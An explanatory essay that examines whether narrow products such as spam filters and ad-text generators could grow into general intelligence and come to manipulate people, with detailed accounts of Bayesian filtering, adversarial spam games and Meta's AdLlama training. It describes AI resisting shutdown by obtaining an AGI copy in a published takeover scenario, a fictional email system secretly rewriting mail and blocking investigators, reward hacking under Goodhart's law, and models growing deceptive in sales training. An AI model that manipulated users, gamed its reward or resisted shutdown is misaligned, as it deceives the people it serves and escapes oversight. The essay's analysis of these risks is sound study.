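# Could Voice Assistants, Ad Generators and Spam Filters Grow into General Intelligence?

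## The argument and its five steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match or exceed people across most or all cognitive tasks. Spam filters, ad generators and the early voice assistants are narrow systems, each built and trained for one kind of task, such as sorting mail. Some writers have suggested that general intelligence could grow out of products like these without anybody setting out to create it, and that the products would drift toward manipulating people as they grew. This would happen because companies define a product's goal as a score that depends on what people do, such as whether they click, reply, buy or complain.

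No single text contains the whole argument. Parts of it appear in a blog post about spam, two novels from 2011, a remark by Elon Musk and a few lines of an academic survey of AI catastrophes. These versions rest on different assumptions, and some of the best-known examples are not about a product that drifts into general intelligence.

### Terms

"General intelligence" is the least settled of the terms. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) found no agreed definition and found that the leading AI companies each promote their own. OpenAI's refers to autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and Google's refers to AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Neither specifies which humans, so the bar could be the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. This vagueness doesn't affect the argument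 about narrow products, because being superb at one thing doesn't count as general intelligence on any of these readings. Google's search engine has recalled facts better than any individual for at least a decade, and nobody has called it AGI. Fletcher and Khan also discuss a proposal by the AI researcher François Chollet to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, because developers can achieve high performance at a known task with enough data. By that measure, a spam filter could become almost perfect at its job without becoming more intelligent.

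A general model falls between a narrow system and AGI. Developers train it on broad data and can then adapt it to many tasks. Large language models are the main example. The same model can draft an email, write an advertisement and answer a spoken question. People dispute whether any existing model is AGI, and Musk has argued in court filings against OpenAI that GPT-4 is.

Most of the other terms concern how a product gets its goal. A formal goal is one written as a quantity that a computer can calculate, such as clicks per view for an ad generator. This quantity is usually a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the maker really wants. A click stands in for interest in the goods, and a press of the "report spam" button stands in for the message being unwanted. When a system optimizes a proxy hard enough, the proxy tends to become a poor measure of what it stood for. This is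 called Goodhart's law.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. For example, an advertising firm might train a language model on its own past ads. Reinforcement learning is training that makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher score. If an ad generator tries several headlines, wordings like the ones that drew clicks become more probable. Showing every attempt to real people is slow, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score an output would earn. The ad generator can then learn from those predictions.

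An agent is a system that chooses actions for their effects and adapts them to reach a goal. An assistant that tries another restaurant when the first one has no free table is an agent. A spam filter that labels each message and gets no information about what happens next is not an agent. The horizon is how far ahead the effects of an action count toward the score in training. An ad generator scored only on the next click has a short horizon, while an assistant scored on whether the user is still subscribing next year has a long one.

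### Where the idea has appeared

The novelist Charles Stross gave the fullest account of how a mail product might become intelligent, in a blog post of December 2010. He observed that spammers were writing software to make each advertisement look like a personal message, while filter developers were writing software to tell people's messages from a program's. Each side gains by beating the other, so an improvement on one side prompts an improvement on the other. In effect, the spammers are trying to pass the Turing test, in which a machine poses as a human in written conversation, and the filter developers are trying to administer it. Stross concluded that if a machine can master language at all, this race is heading towards one that does, an outcome he called the Spamularity.

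In Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity*, the linguist Mark Liberman replied that the history did not fit, because spam was not getting better. A program had recently flooded his site with comments that it had turned into gibberish by replacing words with near-synonyms. He would have given the program a C as undergraduate homework twenty years earlier. Liberman suspected that spamming pays by volume and that convincing prose adds little to the return. One reader commented that humans were inventing all the new tricks on both sides. The reader argued that the race could produce AI only if the software invented the tricks itself, and that AI researchers would probably solve that problem before spammers did. This prediction has turned out to be more accurate than Stross's. Software now writes messages that pass for human ones, but it came from companies that were training general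 models on broad data, not competing over spam.

The academic version of the idea is brief. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger describe several dozen ways AI could cause a global catastrophe. They wrote in 2018 that the world's AGI projects are hard to count, partly because some "may come from very effective narrow AI projects", and they counted 2,700 narrow AI projects among startups alone. Elsewhere they say that "Tool AI", which usually means AI that only answers or calculates and leaves its users to act, could possibly evolve some form of agency. They make both remarks in passing and don't explain how either change would happen. They do distinguish agency from generality, which popular versions of the idea tend to confuse. Their example is a self-driving car, which has a main goal, subgoals and a model of the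 road that includes the consequences of its own moves, but can only drive.

Stross returned to the subject in his novel *Rule 34*, in which an Edinburgh police inspector investigates the gruesome deaths of spammers. Farrell (2012), in *Nudge Science Fiction II*, read the culprit as "a spam filter run amok". The filter models the pathologies of individual people, which lets it identify spammers and con artists and find others it can steer into getting rid of them, by planting cues or by feeding the paranoia of somebody already unstable. Farrell thought manipulation this precise unlikely ever to happen, and presumed that Stross was not trying to predict it. The filter is also not a general intelligence in the ordinary sense; Farrell calls it an intelligence only under "very broad definitions". The plot takes for granted that the software can study individuals closely and put things in their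 way, which a program that only sorts mail cannot do.

The other novel, *Avogadro Corp*, grew out of a lunchtime argument. A friend maintained that human programmers are not clever enough to create anything as clever as themselves, and Hertling (2014), in *the lost kickstarter campaign*, recalled answering with a scenario extrapolated from known programming techniques. In the novel, a large internet company is developing ELOPe, a feature that rewrites emails to make them more persuasive. It works by statistical analysis of text, as the review in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014) explains, and it tailors its suggestions to each recipient using that person's earlier correspondence. ELOPe needs thousands of times more servers than any other project, and the team cannot fix this in the two weeks an executive gives them. A few days before the deadline, the lead engineer, David Ryan, embeds a directive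 in the software to maximize the success of the project and lets it secretly alter any company email that mentions ELOPe. The project then receives thousands of servers. The altered emails also persuade people to build new capabilities for the program, and colleagues who look too closely lose access to their accounts or follow false leads.

Until the night Ryan intervenes, ELOPe keeps to its original job of suggesting wording to users for their own purposes. Ryan then secretly changes its goal, gives it access to the whole company's email and removes the need for users' approval. The part of the plot with some bearing on real products is the earlier one, in which a company, for ordinary business reasons, builds a system whose only skill is getting people to do things.

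Musk's spam example sounds like the same kind of story, but it starts with a machine that is already superintelligent. At a Vanity Fair event in San Francisco in October 2014, the writer Walter Isaacson asked him why AI was dangerous. As quoted in Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans*, Musk began with "a super intelligent machine", particularly one engaged in recursive self-improvement, which means that it keeps redesigning itself to be more capable. He said that if the function this machine optimizes is detrimental to humanity, the effect will be very bad. He then gave an example in which the function is just getting rid of spam and the machine determines that the best way to do so is to get rid of humans.

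Two months earlier, Musk had recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* (2014) noted. His example resembles thought experiments in that literature, such as the "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligent AI fixated on an arbitrary goal. It also involves no manipulation, since the machine removes people and doesn't need to change their minds. The press introduced the version about products. In *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, Geier (2014) omitted the words about a superintelligent machine from the quotation and told Fortune readers that the danger could arise from something as simple as the program they use to erase spam.

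A more recent scenario does feature a commercial product that becomes general. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells several stories in which AI kills all or almost all humans, and presents them as avoidable. In one, a social media company uses a narrow AI to produce engaging content. The AI works out that people might shut it off and that it would need skills in many more areas to prevent this. To get them, it sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AGI company, obtains a copy of that company's AGI and asks the copy to upgrade it. Its generality therefore comes from a company that built an AGI on purpose. The dangerous motive, its interest in survival, comes from training data rather than from its engagement score, because many narrow systems in the story learned by imitating human behavior and picked up human-like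 desires along the way.

### The five steps

Put together from these pieces, the argument that a narrow product could grow into a dangerous general system has five steps.

1. Doing the narrow task better takes broader understanding. To catch a cleverly disguised advertisement, a filter has to capture more of what people write to each other and why.
2. The product therefore becomes general. Its makers keep paying for better performance, and the understanding adds up until the system can handle most cognitive tasks.
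3. The product's score depends on what people do, so changing people raises it. An ad generator can earn more clicks by finding readers who want the goods, and also by making readers easier to tempt.
4. The system comes to pursue the score by manipulating people.
5. With general ability, this endangers humanity.

Stross argues for steps 1 and 2 in his blog post, and Turchin and Denkenberger assert something like step 2 without arguing for it. The two novels dramatize step 4, manipulation in pursuit of a goal, though in *Avogadro Corp* an engineer planted the goal. Musk's remark concerns only the danger in step 5, and it is about a machine that has general ability from the start.

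The argument depends heavily on the "therefore" in step 2. Search engines and spreadsheets passed human performance at their own tasks long ago without becoming general, so success at a narrow task is not enough. Something also has to make breadth the cheapest way to improve. Liberman argued that for spammers, in 2010 at least, sending more of the same was cheaper.

Either the claims about ability (steps 1 and 2) or the claim about the score (step 3) can also be false while the other is true. An ad generator that never learns to do anything but write ads can still raise its score by changing readers, if its makers score it by clicks. Text that makes people anxious may get more clicks than text that informs them, and the generator can find such text by trial and error without understanding anything else. Turchin and Denkenberger attribute Facebook addiction to the AI-driven news feed. They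 count it as a mild present-day example of a possible future AI "drug" and list it among the risks of narrow AI.

Suppose instead that a mail filter becomes general, but its developers train it only on a fixed archive of messages that people labeled years ago. Its score depends on those labels, which its outputs cannot change. Steps 1 and 2 then hold, but step 3 fails. Evidence that products are becoming more general is therefore not evidence that their scores reward manipulation, nor would a proven case of a manipulative news feed be evidence that the feed is on its way to AGI.

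### What counts as manipulation

Step 4 depends on the meaning of "manipulation", which philosophers still dispute even when only humans are involved. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identified four properties that definitions draw on (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), without trying to settle the dispute. They also asked how to detect each property in a system whose designers never meant it to manipulate anyone.

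In their sense, an incentive exists when a behavior increases the reward the system receives in training. One way to look for an incentive is to draw a diagram of causes. If a path leads from the system's action to its score through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to control that state. For an ad generator, the path runs from the text through the reader's mood to the click. The incentive is stronger where people are easy to influence, and a longer horizon gives the system more opportunity to influence them. No recommender system can get a user addicted in a single step, but one that optimizes over many steps could try. One has to look at the whole training setup, because the formula for the score may not reveal everything. For example, a language model that learns by imitating novels and internet text can pick up manipulation from the people in them.

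This restates step 3 more carefully, but it does not establish step 4. A system can have an incentive to influence people and never act on it, because it had too little data, training or capacity, or because training produced another strategy that worked well enough.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. It is hard to decide what the person has to be unaware of. Most people know that an advertisement is meant to get them to spend money but have no idea how a program chose its words. Others may not realize that a program is involved. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer will fit every context.

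Some cases make harm a less obvious requirement than it first seems. Making organ donation the default, with an opt-out, greatly increases registrations by exploiting inertia, and many would call the result good. A program that picks the order of math exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. Researchers have tried to measure harm against how the person would have changed without the system, but this requires deciding what "without" means. For a news feed, it could mean posts in random order, a competitor's feed, or no feed at all. It also requires judging whether the difference was for the worse, which is a political judgment when the beliefs are political.

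Intent is the hardest of the four to ascribe to software, but without it a single accident could count as manipulation. While a system is learning, it may try actions more or less at random, and one of these may happen to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behavior if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. They add that this kind of intent implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

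Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner offer a more exact definition. They count an action as intended, roughly, if the system performed it, could have done something else, and had no option with higher expected utility according to its own world model and utility function. Henry Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, worked from criminal law and requires among other things that the system foresees the result and benefits from it. Applying either definition requires knowing what the system expects to happen. A classical chess program calculates the consequences of its moves explicitly, and a programmer can print them out. Language models and many systems trained by reinforcement learning have no such list, and whatever expectations they have are implicit in a very large set of numbers that researchers can so far interpret only in part. The same headline playing on fear might come from something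 like a plan, or from a habit that clicks reinforced without any representation of the reader. Financial regulators have faced a version of this problem, and the United States requires market manipulation to be intentional while the United Kingdom does not.

Experimenters can test for planning by observing a system's behavior. Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions influenced the world in a different way. An experimenter could therefore change what people respond to and see whether the system adapts. If alarming headlines stop drawing clicks and the ad generator finds another way to keep readers clicking, planning becomes a reasonable explanation. The test needs care, though, because almost any click-trained system will change its headlines after enough retraining, and in that case the adaptation happens in the training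 process, which the company runs.

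## Spam filters: sorting mail against senders who adapt

Of the three products, only the spam filter has an opponent, and Stross based his prediction on the contest between them. In outline, the filter simply estimates how likely a message is to be spam and compares that estimate with a threshold.

### From message to verdict

The classic design counts words. Developers collect a pile of spam and a pile of good mail, and the program records how often each word appears in each pile. When a new message arrives, the program combines the figures for its words using Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability in light of evidence. The rule is easiest to apply to odds:

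odds after seeing a word = odds before × (word's frequency in spam ÷ word's frequency in good mail)

Suppose spam and good mail are equally common, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. "Prize" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of good mail, so it multiplies the odds by 20. "Meeting" appears in 2% of spam and 10% of good mail, so it multiplies them by 0.2. A message with both words has odds of 20 × 0.2 = 4 to 1, which is a spam probability of 0.8. Multiplying like this assumes that the words occur independently within spam and within good mail. They don't, which is why programmers call the method "naive" Bayes, but it works well in practice.

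Whether 0.8 is high enough to block the message depends on how much worse it is to block a good message than to let spam through. If it is 99 times as bad, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed 99 to 1, a probability of 0.99. The filter therefore delivers this message, even though it is probably spam.

*A Plan for Spam*, by the programmer Paul Graham (2002), described a working filter of this kind. Graham trained it on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For each new message, it used only the fifteen words whose spam probabilities were furthest from neutral, and it blocked anything that scored above 0.9. To protect legitimate mail, he counted each word's appearances in it twice. On his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate messages. His *Better Bayesian Filtering* traced Bayesian spam filters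 to two papers from 1998, the better of which caught 92% of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail.

Graham had spent six months writing rules by hand. Counting words turned up evidence he had missed, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which indicated spam as reliably as any pornographic term. The program had no representation of what any message meant. Graham had asked how much of the job software could do "short of AI", and it could do nearly all of it for one programmer's mail in 2002.

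### The contest with spammers

Spammers adapt, though, for example by disguising words with digits in place of letters. This defeats a fixed list of forbidden words, but Graham pointed out that a retrained Bayesian filter can use the disguised spelling as evidence of spam, because honest senders almost never write it.

Adding innocent words is harder to counter. A message that contains "prize" and a second word equally typical of spam has odds of 20 × 20 = 400 to 1 of being spam, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting", the odds fall to 80 to 1, just under the threshold, and the message gets through with no change to its sales pitch.

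*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added, so adding up to 20 words is worthwhile. The filter loses 1 point for passing a spam and 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a good message. Each side knows the other's scoring and methods, which real opponents don't.

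They tested the model on messages from a linguistics mailing list that had received 481 spams. With the lowest penalty for blocking good mail, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spams when the spammer changed nothing and all 481 when the spammer added words. They then built a filter designed to account for the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, it works out which original spams a clever spammer would have turned into that message, and counts their probability as well. This filter missed 93 spams and blocked no good mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, it missed 164 spams, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

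Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, and neither settled on a fixed strategy. Once spam was full of innocent words, retraining made those words look suspicious, so the spammer stopped using them. The next retraining made them look innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's score alternated between two values. Stross's prediction depends on each round building on the one before, but here the same two rounds repeated. The contest was very restricted, since the spammer could only add words and the filter could only count them, so a richer one might well produce lasting progress. Still, an endless contest clearly doesn't have to make either side more capable. Dalvi and colleagues expected that people would always need to step in, because spammers are resourceful and unpredictable.

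Disguised letters were still a problem two decades later. Google (2023) listed lookalike characters, invisible characters and keyword stuffing among the tricks that its classifiers faced. It responded with RETVec, which converts words into numbers before the classifier processes them. RETVec encodes a word's characters and passes them through a small neural network. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023, *RETVec*) trained this network on pairs of variants of the same word until misspelled versions produced nearly the same numbers as the original, so the classifier receives almost the same input for "pr1ze" as for "prize".

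On Google's internal test mail, with the filter set to flag 0.80% of good messages wrongly, RETVec caught 38% of the spam that the previous version had missed. Total spam caught rose by only about half a percentage point, which implies that misses fell from roughly 1.3% of spam to 0.8%. In Gmail, Google reported 19.4% fewer false positives (good messages marked as spam) and an 83% cut in the model's use of AI chips. Google called this one of its largest defense upgrades in recent years. The upgrade added tolerance for odd spelling, which is a long way from a broader understanding of what people write to each other.

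### Language models on both sides

Spammers now have general models too. In June 2026 Google sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime operation, alleging that the group had used Google's own model, according to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026). Phishing messages trick people into handing over passwords or money, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a phishing email tailored to one person at less than a cent. At that price, convincing prose is worth generating even if, as Liberman thought, it adds little to a spammer's return.

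Mail services have responded with their own language models. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, announced that Gmail had trained one on phishing, malware and spam, and that it blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user reports a day. Wen put Gmail's overall blocking rate at more than 99.9%. Microsoft has used a language model to detect phishing since April 2025, and Cohen (2025), in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish*, reported that it was over 99.99% accurate and blocked a million emails a day. These numbers are hard to interpret because neither announcement gives a false-positive rate, and a filter can catch more spam by also blocking more legitimate mail.

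These models work alongside older methods. Microsoft combines large and small language models with other kinds of machine learning. The second new Gmail model that Wen describes acts on messages that have already been flagged. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) describes a commercial filter that first checks headers and other information outside the text, and analyzes the subject and body only if the message looks suspicious. An older ITPro article, *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, reported that Gmail delayed fewer than 0.05% of messages for a more rigorous check.

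The main reason to work in stages is volume. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, or about 14 billion a day. In *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025), a classifier based on word statistics took 0.067 milliseconds per email on an ordinary processor, while DistilBERT, a small language model, took 7.4 milliseconds on a graphics chip. At those speeds, 14 billion messages a day would keep about 11 processors or more than 1,200 graphics chips running around the clock, though Google could easily afford either.

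Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Argo*, estimated that using a large general model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to label the importance of all email would cost $5–10 billion a month. Their own system cut the cost by a factor of about 150, with little loss of quality, by using small language models and simple trained classifiers. Catching spam is a different task from sorting mail by importance, but it involves the same problem of volume.

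Prices are also falling fast. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) reports costs of 1.5 to 10 cents per 1,000 decisions for four current models. At those prices, checking the spam that Gmail blocks would cost between $0.2 million and $1.5 million a day. The cheapest and most accurate model was Jev, which can return only a decision and a confidence level. It caught 98% of the phishing but wrongly flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate emails in the test. The models saw only a few fields for each email, such as the sender, the subject line and a count of spelling errors, so the test is weak evidence of how well they would do with the full text. Given the falling prices, I would not assume that cost will permanently keep general models out of mail filtering.

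### What the contest forces a filter to learn

The best case that spam filters could grow into general intelligence comes from business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a boss or a supplier and asks for a payment. "Please send this month's invoice to our new account" reads the same whether it is honest or not. The email may contain no link or odd spelling, and if the fraudster has taken over a real mailbox, the sender's record is clean. To catch it, a filter needs some representation of what the sender wants and whether the request makes sense between these two people. Microsoft uses language models built to identify an attacker's intent, and credits them with blocking 140,000 of these emails a day. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025) found that fairly small models could sort phishing by what the attacker wanted the reader to do. This supports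 step 1 of the argument, since a broader grasp of language improved the filtering.

Most fraud is easier to detect. In *PhishSigma++*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an email that claims to come from a company's IT desk and displays a link to the company's website, but the sender's address and the link's actual destination share a different domain. Their detector looks for such mismatches between the brand, the sender and the links, and checks the wording only for a few categories of keyword.

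Shang and colleagues then padded the malicious emails with innocent words and measured each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malicious mail caught with the share of flagged mail that was malicious (1 is perfect). A Bayesian filter's score fell to 0.02 and a DistilBERT model's to 0.73, while their own detector's fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. A phisher can keep rewriting the text but usually needs the link to commit the fraud. However, the padding wasn't designed to fool their detector, and they didn't test it against attackers who adapt their headers to it.

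Sending patterns are another signal that is easy to check. A new domain that suddenly emails a million strangers is suspicious even if the messages are well written. In an interview for *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026), Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, described the task as recognizing patterns of behavior and the actors behind them. She called it "a game of volume"; Gmail blocks more than 100 million phishing attempts a day.

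Filters therefore do best when they use evidence that is hard to fake. In 2002 that included wording, because spammers had to make a sales pitch. Wording is weaker evidence now that anyone can generate fluent text for a fraction of a cent, so filters are under some pressure to rely less on language and more on links, accounts and sending history.

Better reading also stops helping at some point against the invoice fraud. If the real and fake requests are word for word the same, only facts outside the message can distinguish them, such as whether the supplier has actually changed banks. The filter could get these facts from payment records, or an employee could phone the supplier. A filter that made the call itself would be turning into an agent, but sorting mail doesn't require a company to build one.

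### Mail that nobody sees

Even a sophisticated spam filter has very little influence on people. It delivers a message or hides it, and sometimes adds a warning. These decisions do matter, since someone could miss out on a job if the filter wrongly hid the offer. The Independent's *Google confirms Gmail filtering issue as users are flooded with warning emails* (2026) reported that during a Gmail fault in January 2026, promotions flooded people's inboxes under banners telling them to be careful. But the filter doesn't write the mail, so it can't search for the words that work best on a reader, and it can't act against senders as the machine in Musk's example does.

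A spam filter affects its own future training because its sorting influences which mistakes users notice and correct. Graham proposed giving users two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that their choices would keep the filter up to date. But users report spam in their inbox far more often than they correct good mail marked as spam, because they rarely see the good messages in the spam folder. Graham noted that this gets worse as filters improve, because people stop checking what a very good filter has caught.

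This error can grow with each retraining. In the earlier example, suppose the filter hides half of the good messages that contain "prize", such as invitations to a school prize-giving. Nobody rescues them, and the developers count unrescued mail as spam. The word now seems to appear in about 0.5% of good mail instead of 1%, so at the next retraining it multiplies the odds of spam by about 40 instead of 20. The new version hides more of the invitations, and the percentage drops again. Developers can stop this by having people check a sample of hidden mail, or by delivering some borderline messages to see how users respond.

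This loop distorts the filter's data without changing anyone's opinions. A parent who never sees the invitation thinks the same of prize-givings as before. Ordinary training doesn't reward the distortion either, because it doesn't score a verdict by its effect on later labels.

A company could change that by scoring the filter on how few complaints it receives over the following months. Hiding more mail would then raise the score, since people don't complain about messages they don't know they missed. The filter would be rewarded for covertly keeping users uninformed, which could harm them, but all it could do to them would still be to withhold mail.

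## Ad-text generators: writing to raise clicks

Unlike a spam filter, an ad generator writes the words itself, and the company running it can count how many people act on them.

Marketers had software for raising clicks well before language models could write usable copy. In 2016, about 70 large companies used Persado's software, which suggested subject lines for marketing emails (Clancy, 2016, *This Software Could Persuade More People to Open Your Marketing Emails*). It used records of how millions of earlier messages had performed to pick wording likely to appeal to a particular demographic group, including words likely to provoke an emotional response. Persado won customers by testing its subject lines against those written by the customers' own staff. Caesars Entertainment ran close to 50 such tests and found that the software's lines raised the open rate by 24% in some cases, presumably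 the better ones. Still, a program with no general command of language could already beat professional writers at getting people to open an email.

### How Meta trained AdLlama

AdLlama is a language model that Meta trained to write Facebook ads that get more clicks. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, who all work or used to work at Meta, describe its training and a large trial in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In a tool called Text Generation, an advertiser types in an ad and the model suggests other ways to word it. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of the text. Meta's delivery system then favors whichever performs best.

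Meta started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, its general-purpose chat model (parameters are the numbers adjusted during training). It first fine-tuned the model to imitate examples of rewritten ads. A larger language model and contractors wrote the examples, following instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". This taught the model how to reword ads, but not which wordings attract more clicks.

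Meta used old click data. Advertisers had long tested several human-written texts for the same ad, keeping the image, title and targeting the same, so the wording was a likely reason for any difference in click rate. Meta built about 7 million pairs of texts from these tests and marked which text in each pair had the higher click rate.

It then trained a reward model on the pairs. The reward model gives each text a number, r, and the difference between two numbers determines how likely the first text is to beat the second:

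probability that text 1 beats text 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the numbers are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 0.28 makes it 57%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probabilities to the texts that won. Jiang and colleagues also tried a model that predicted each text's click rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

On pairs it had not seen in training, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors are probably due to noise in the data. Meta required at least 2,000 views per text. At a true click rate of 3%, that minimum gives about 60 clicks, give or take 8 by luck, so the weaker of two similar texts will often have "won". Even a small edge over guessing can be worth having across hundreds of thousands of ads.

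The last stage was reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring the ads that the language model wrote. The quantity that Meta maximized was the average, over many ads, of

r(x, y) − β × KL(new model, reference model) − α × length(y)

Here x is the prompt containing the advertiser's text and y is the model's version. The first term, r(x, y), is the predicted reward. The second penalizes the model for departing from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities for the same texts differ. The third term penalizes length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta added it because the model tended to write ads that were too long. The constants β and α set the weights of the two penalties.

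If β is 0.1 and the new model is 100 times as likely as the reference model to open an ad with "Last chance", each such ad incurs a penalty of about 0.46 (0.1 times the natural logarithm of 100, which is about 4.6). The change improves the overall score only if the reward model scores these ads higher than the alternatives by roughly that much. The penalty therefore keeps the model close to ordinary ad-writing unless the predicted gain is large.

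The penalties were not enough by themselves. As Jiang and colleagues continued training, the predicted reward kept rising, but the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The language model had started to produce text that the reward model wrongly scored highly, an example of Goodhart's law. To decide which version to release, the researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and asked people to compare a small sample of texts.

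### The trial

Meta ran the trial from February 16 to April 25, 2024, randomly giving 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the model trained only by imitation. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two more clicks per 1,000 views. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296).

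AdLlama very likely raised clicks, but the size of the gain is quite uncertain. The estimate is 6.7%, and the standard error that Jiang and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 13%. The relative difference was larger in the raw click rates, which were 3.04% and 3.44% before adjustment for the advertisers' past performance and other characteristics.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8, though they didn't create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers preferred its suggestions. But because Meta's delivery system favors the best-performing version of an ad, more versions could raise the click rate even if each text were no better than before. The trial compared two tools as advertisers used them, so it can't separate the effect of better wording from the effect of having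 more versions.

Clicks are also a proxy here. Jiang and colleagues say the true goal is usually purchases per view, but they used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. An ad that hints at a discount the shop doesn't offer, for example, could get plenty of clicks but few sales.

The researchers did not measure whether AdLlama's texts were more deceptive than the other model's, or whether the people who clicked were worse off for it. The trial therefore shows that training on clicks increases them, but it is not evidence for or against manipulation. Manipulation is worth testing for, because training language models to win customers in simulated sales competitions has increased their deceptive claims.

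One safeguard is that an advertiser has to select each text before anyone else sees it. This should catch claims that would embarrass the business, but it won't catch misleading ones that the business is happy to make. AdLlama's training did not account for this step, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future reward model could weight a text's click rate by how likely advertisers are to select it. That would probably make the tool more useful, but it would also partly reward the model for appealing to the person who is supposed to check its work.

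### A general model made narrower

AdLlama developed in the opposite direction from step 2 of the argument, in which a narrow product becomes general. Llama 2 Chat could already answer questions and hold a conversation on most subjects before Meta trained it on ads. It learned language from a vast amount of general text, and the later stages taught it how to reword an ad and which wordings get clicked. Seven million comparisons between ads contain very little that would teach a model to do arithmetic or plan a trip.

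AdLlama offers some support for step 1, the claim that doing the narrow task better takes broader understanding. Meta evidently thought that a model with a broad command of language was the right starting point for writing ads. But the company already had such a model, so it didn't need to develop one through its ad business. This is a problem for step 2, because a narrow product can benefit from general ability by adapting an existing general model, without becoming general itself.

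Step 3 is the claim that changing people raises the product's score. During AdLlama's training, no reader saw the texts. The reward model scored each text once and stayed fixed, so the same text would have earned the same score regardless of how earlier ads had affected the public. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, there was no path from the model's text to its score through a reader's state of mind.

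The training could still reward taking advantage of traits readers already had. If anxious people clicked on "Last chance" in the old data, the reward model learned to favor "Last chance", and AdLlama learned to write it. But the training didn't reward AdLlama for making anyone more anxious. There may be a small exception, because the old click rates probably include people who saw the same ad several times. A text that wore readers down over repeated views would then have had a slight advantage, but only during the life of that ad.

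Repeated retraining could change this. Jiang and colleagues describe their work as a single round of training on historical data and propose using the results of AdLlama's own ads in later rounds. Suppose a year of "Last chance" ads makes readers quicker to click on anything urgent. A reward model trained on the new data would score urgent wording higher, and the next AdLlama would write more of it. A spam filter can drift similarly when its own decisions distort its data, but here the ads would change the readers themselves.

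Even in this loop, each ad gets credit only for its own clicks. If an ad made readers more excitable and they clicked more on later ads as a result, those extra clicks would not raise the first ad's score. Training would directly reward making readers more excitable only if the later clicks counted toward the score of the system that caused them. Meta could count them that way by scoring a generator on everything the same readers click over a year. It could also do so less deliberately, by running several generators on separate groups of readers and keeping the one with the best long-run record.

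### How much Meta and Google have automated

AdLlama only suggests words, but both companies now also sell software that decides who sees an ad, where it appears and how much to pay for the space.

With Meta's version, Advantage+, the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country and some material, and the system decides who sees which version of the ad, where and at what price (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*). A newer system, Andromeda, has changed how Meta matches ads to people. Advertisers used to aim one campaign at a chosen group. Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) reports that agencies now upload many different ads for a broad audience, and Meta's AI works out which messages and formats suit which users. One client asked for 300 pieces of material, and the number grew to 1,000 once the agency had planned for four types of customer.

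This kind of matching can raise clicks without changing anyone, for example by showing ads for running shoes to runners. It can also find the message a particular person is least able to resist. This doesn't require a text generator, because human writers can supply the thousand versions.

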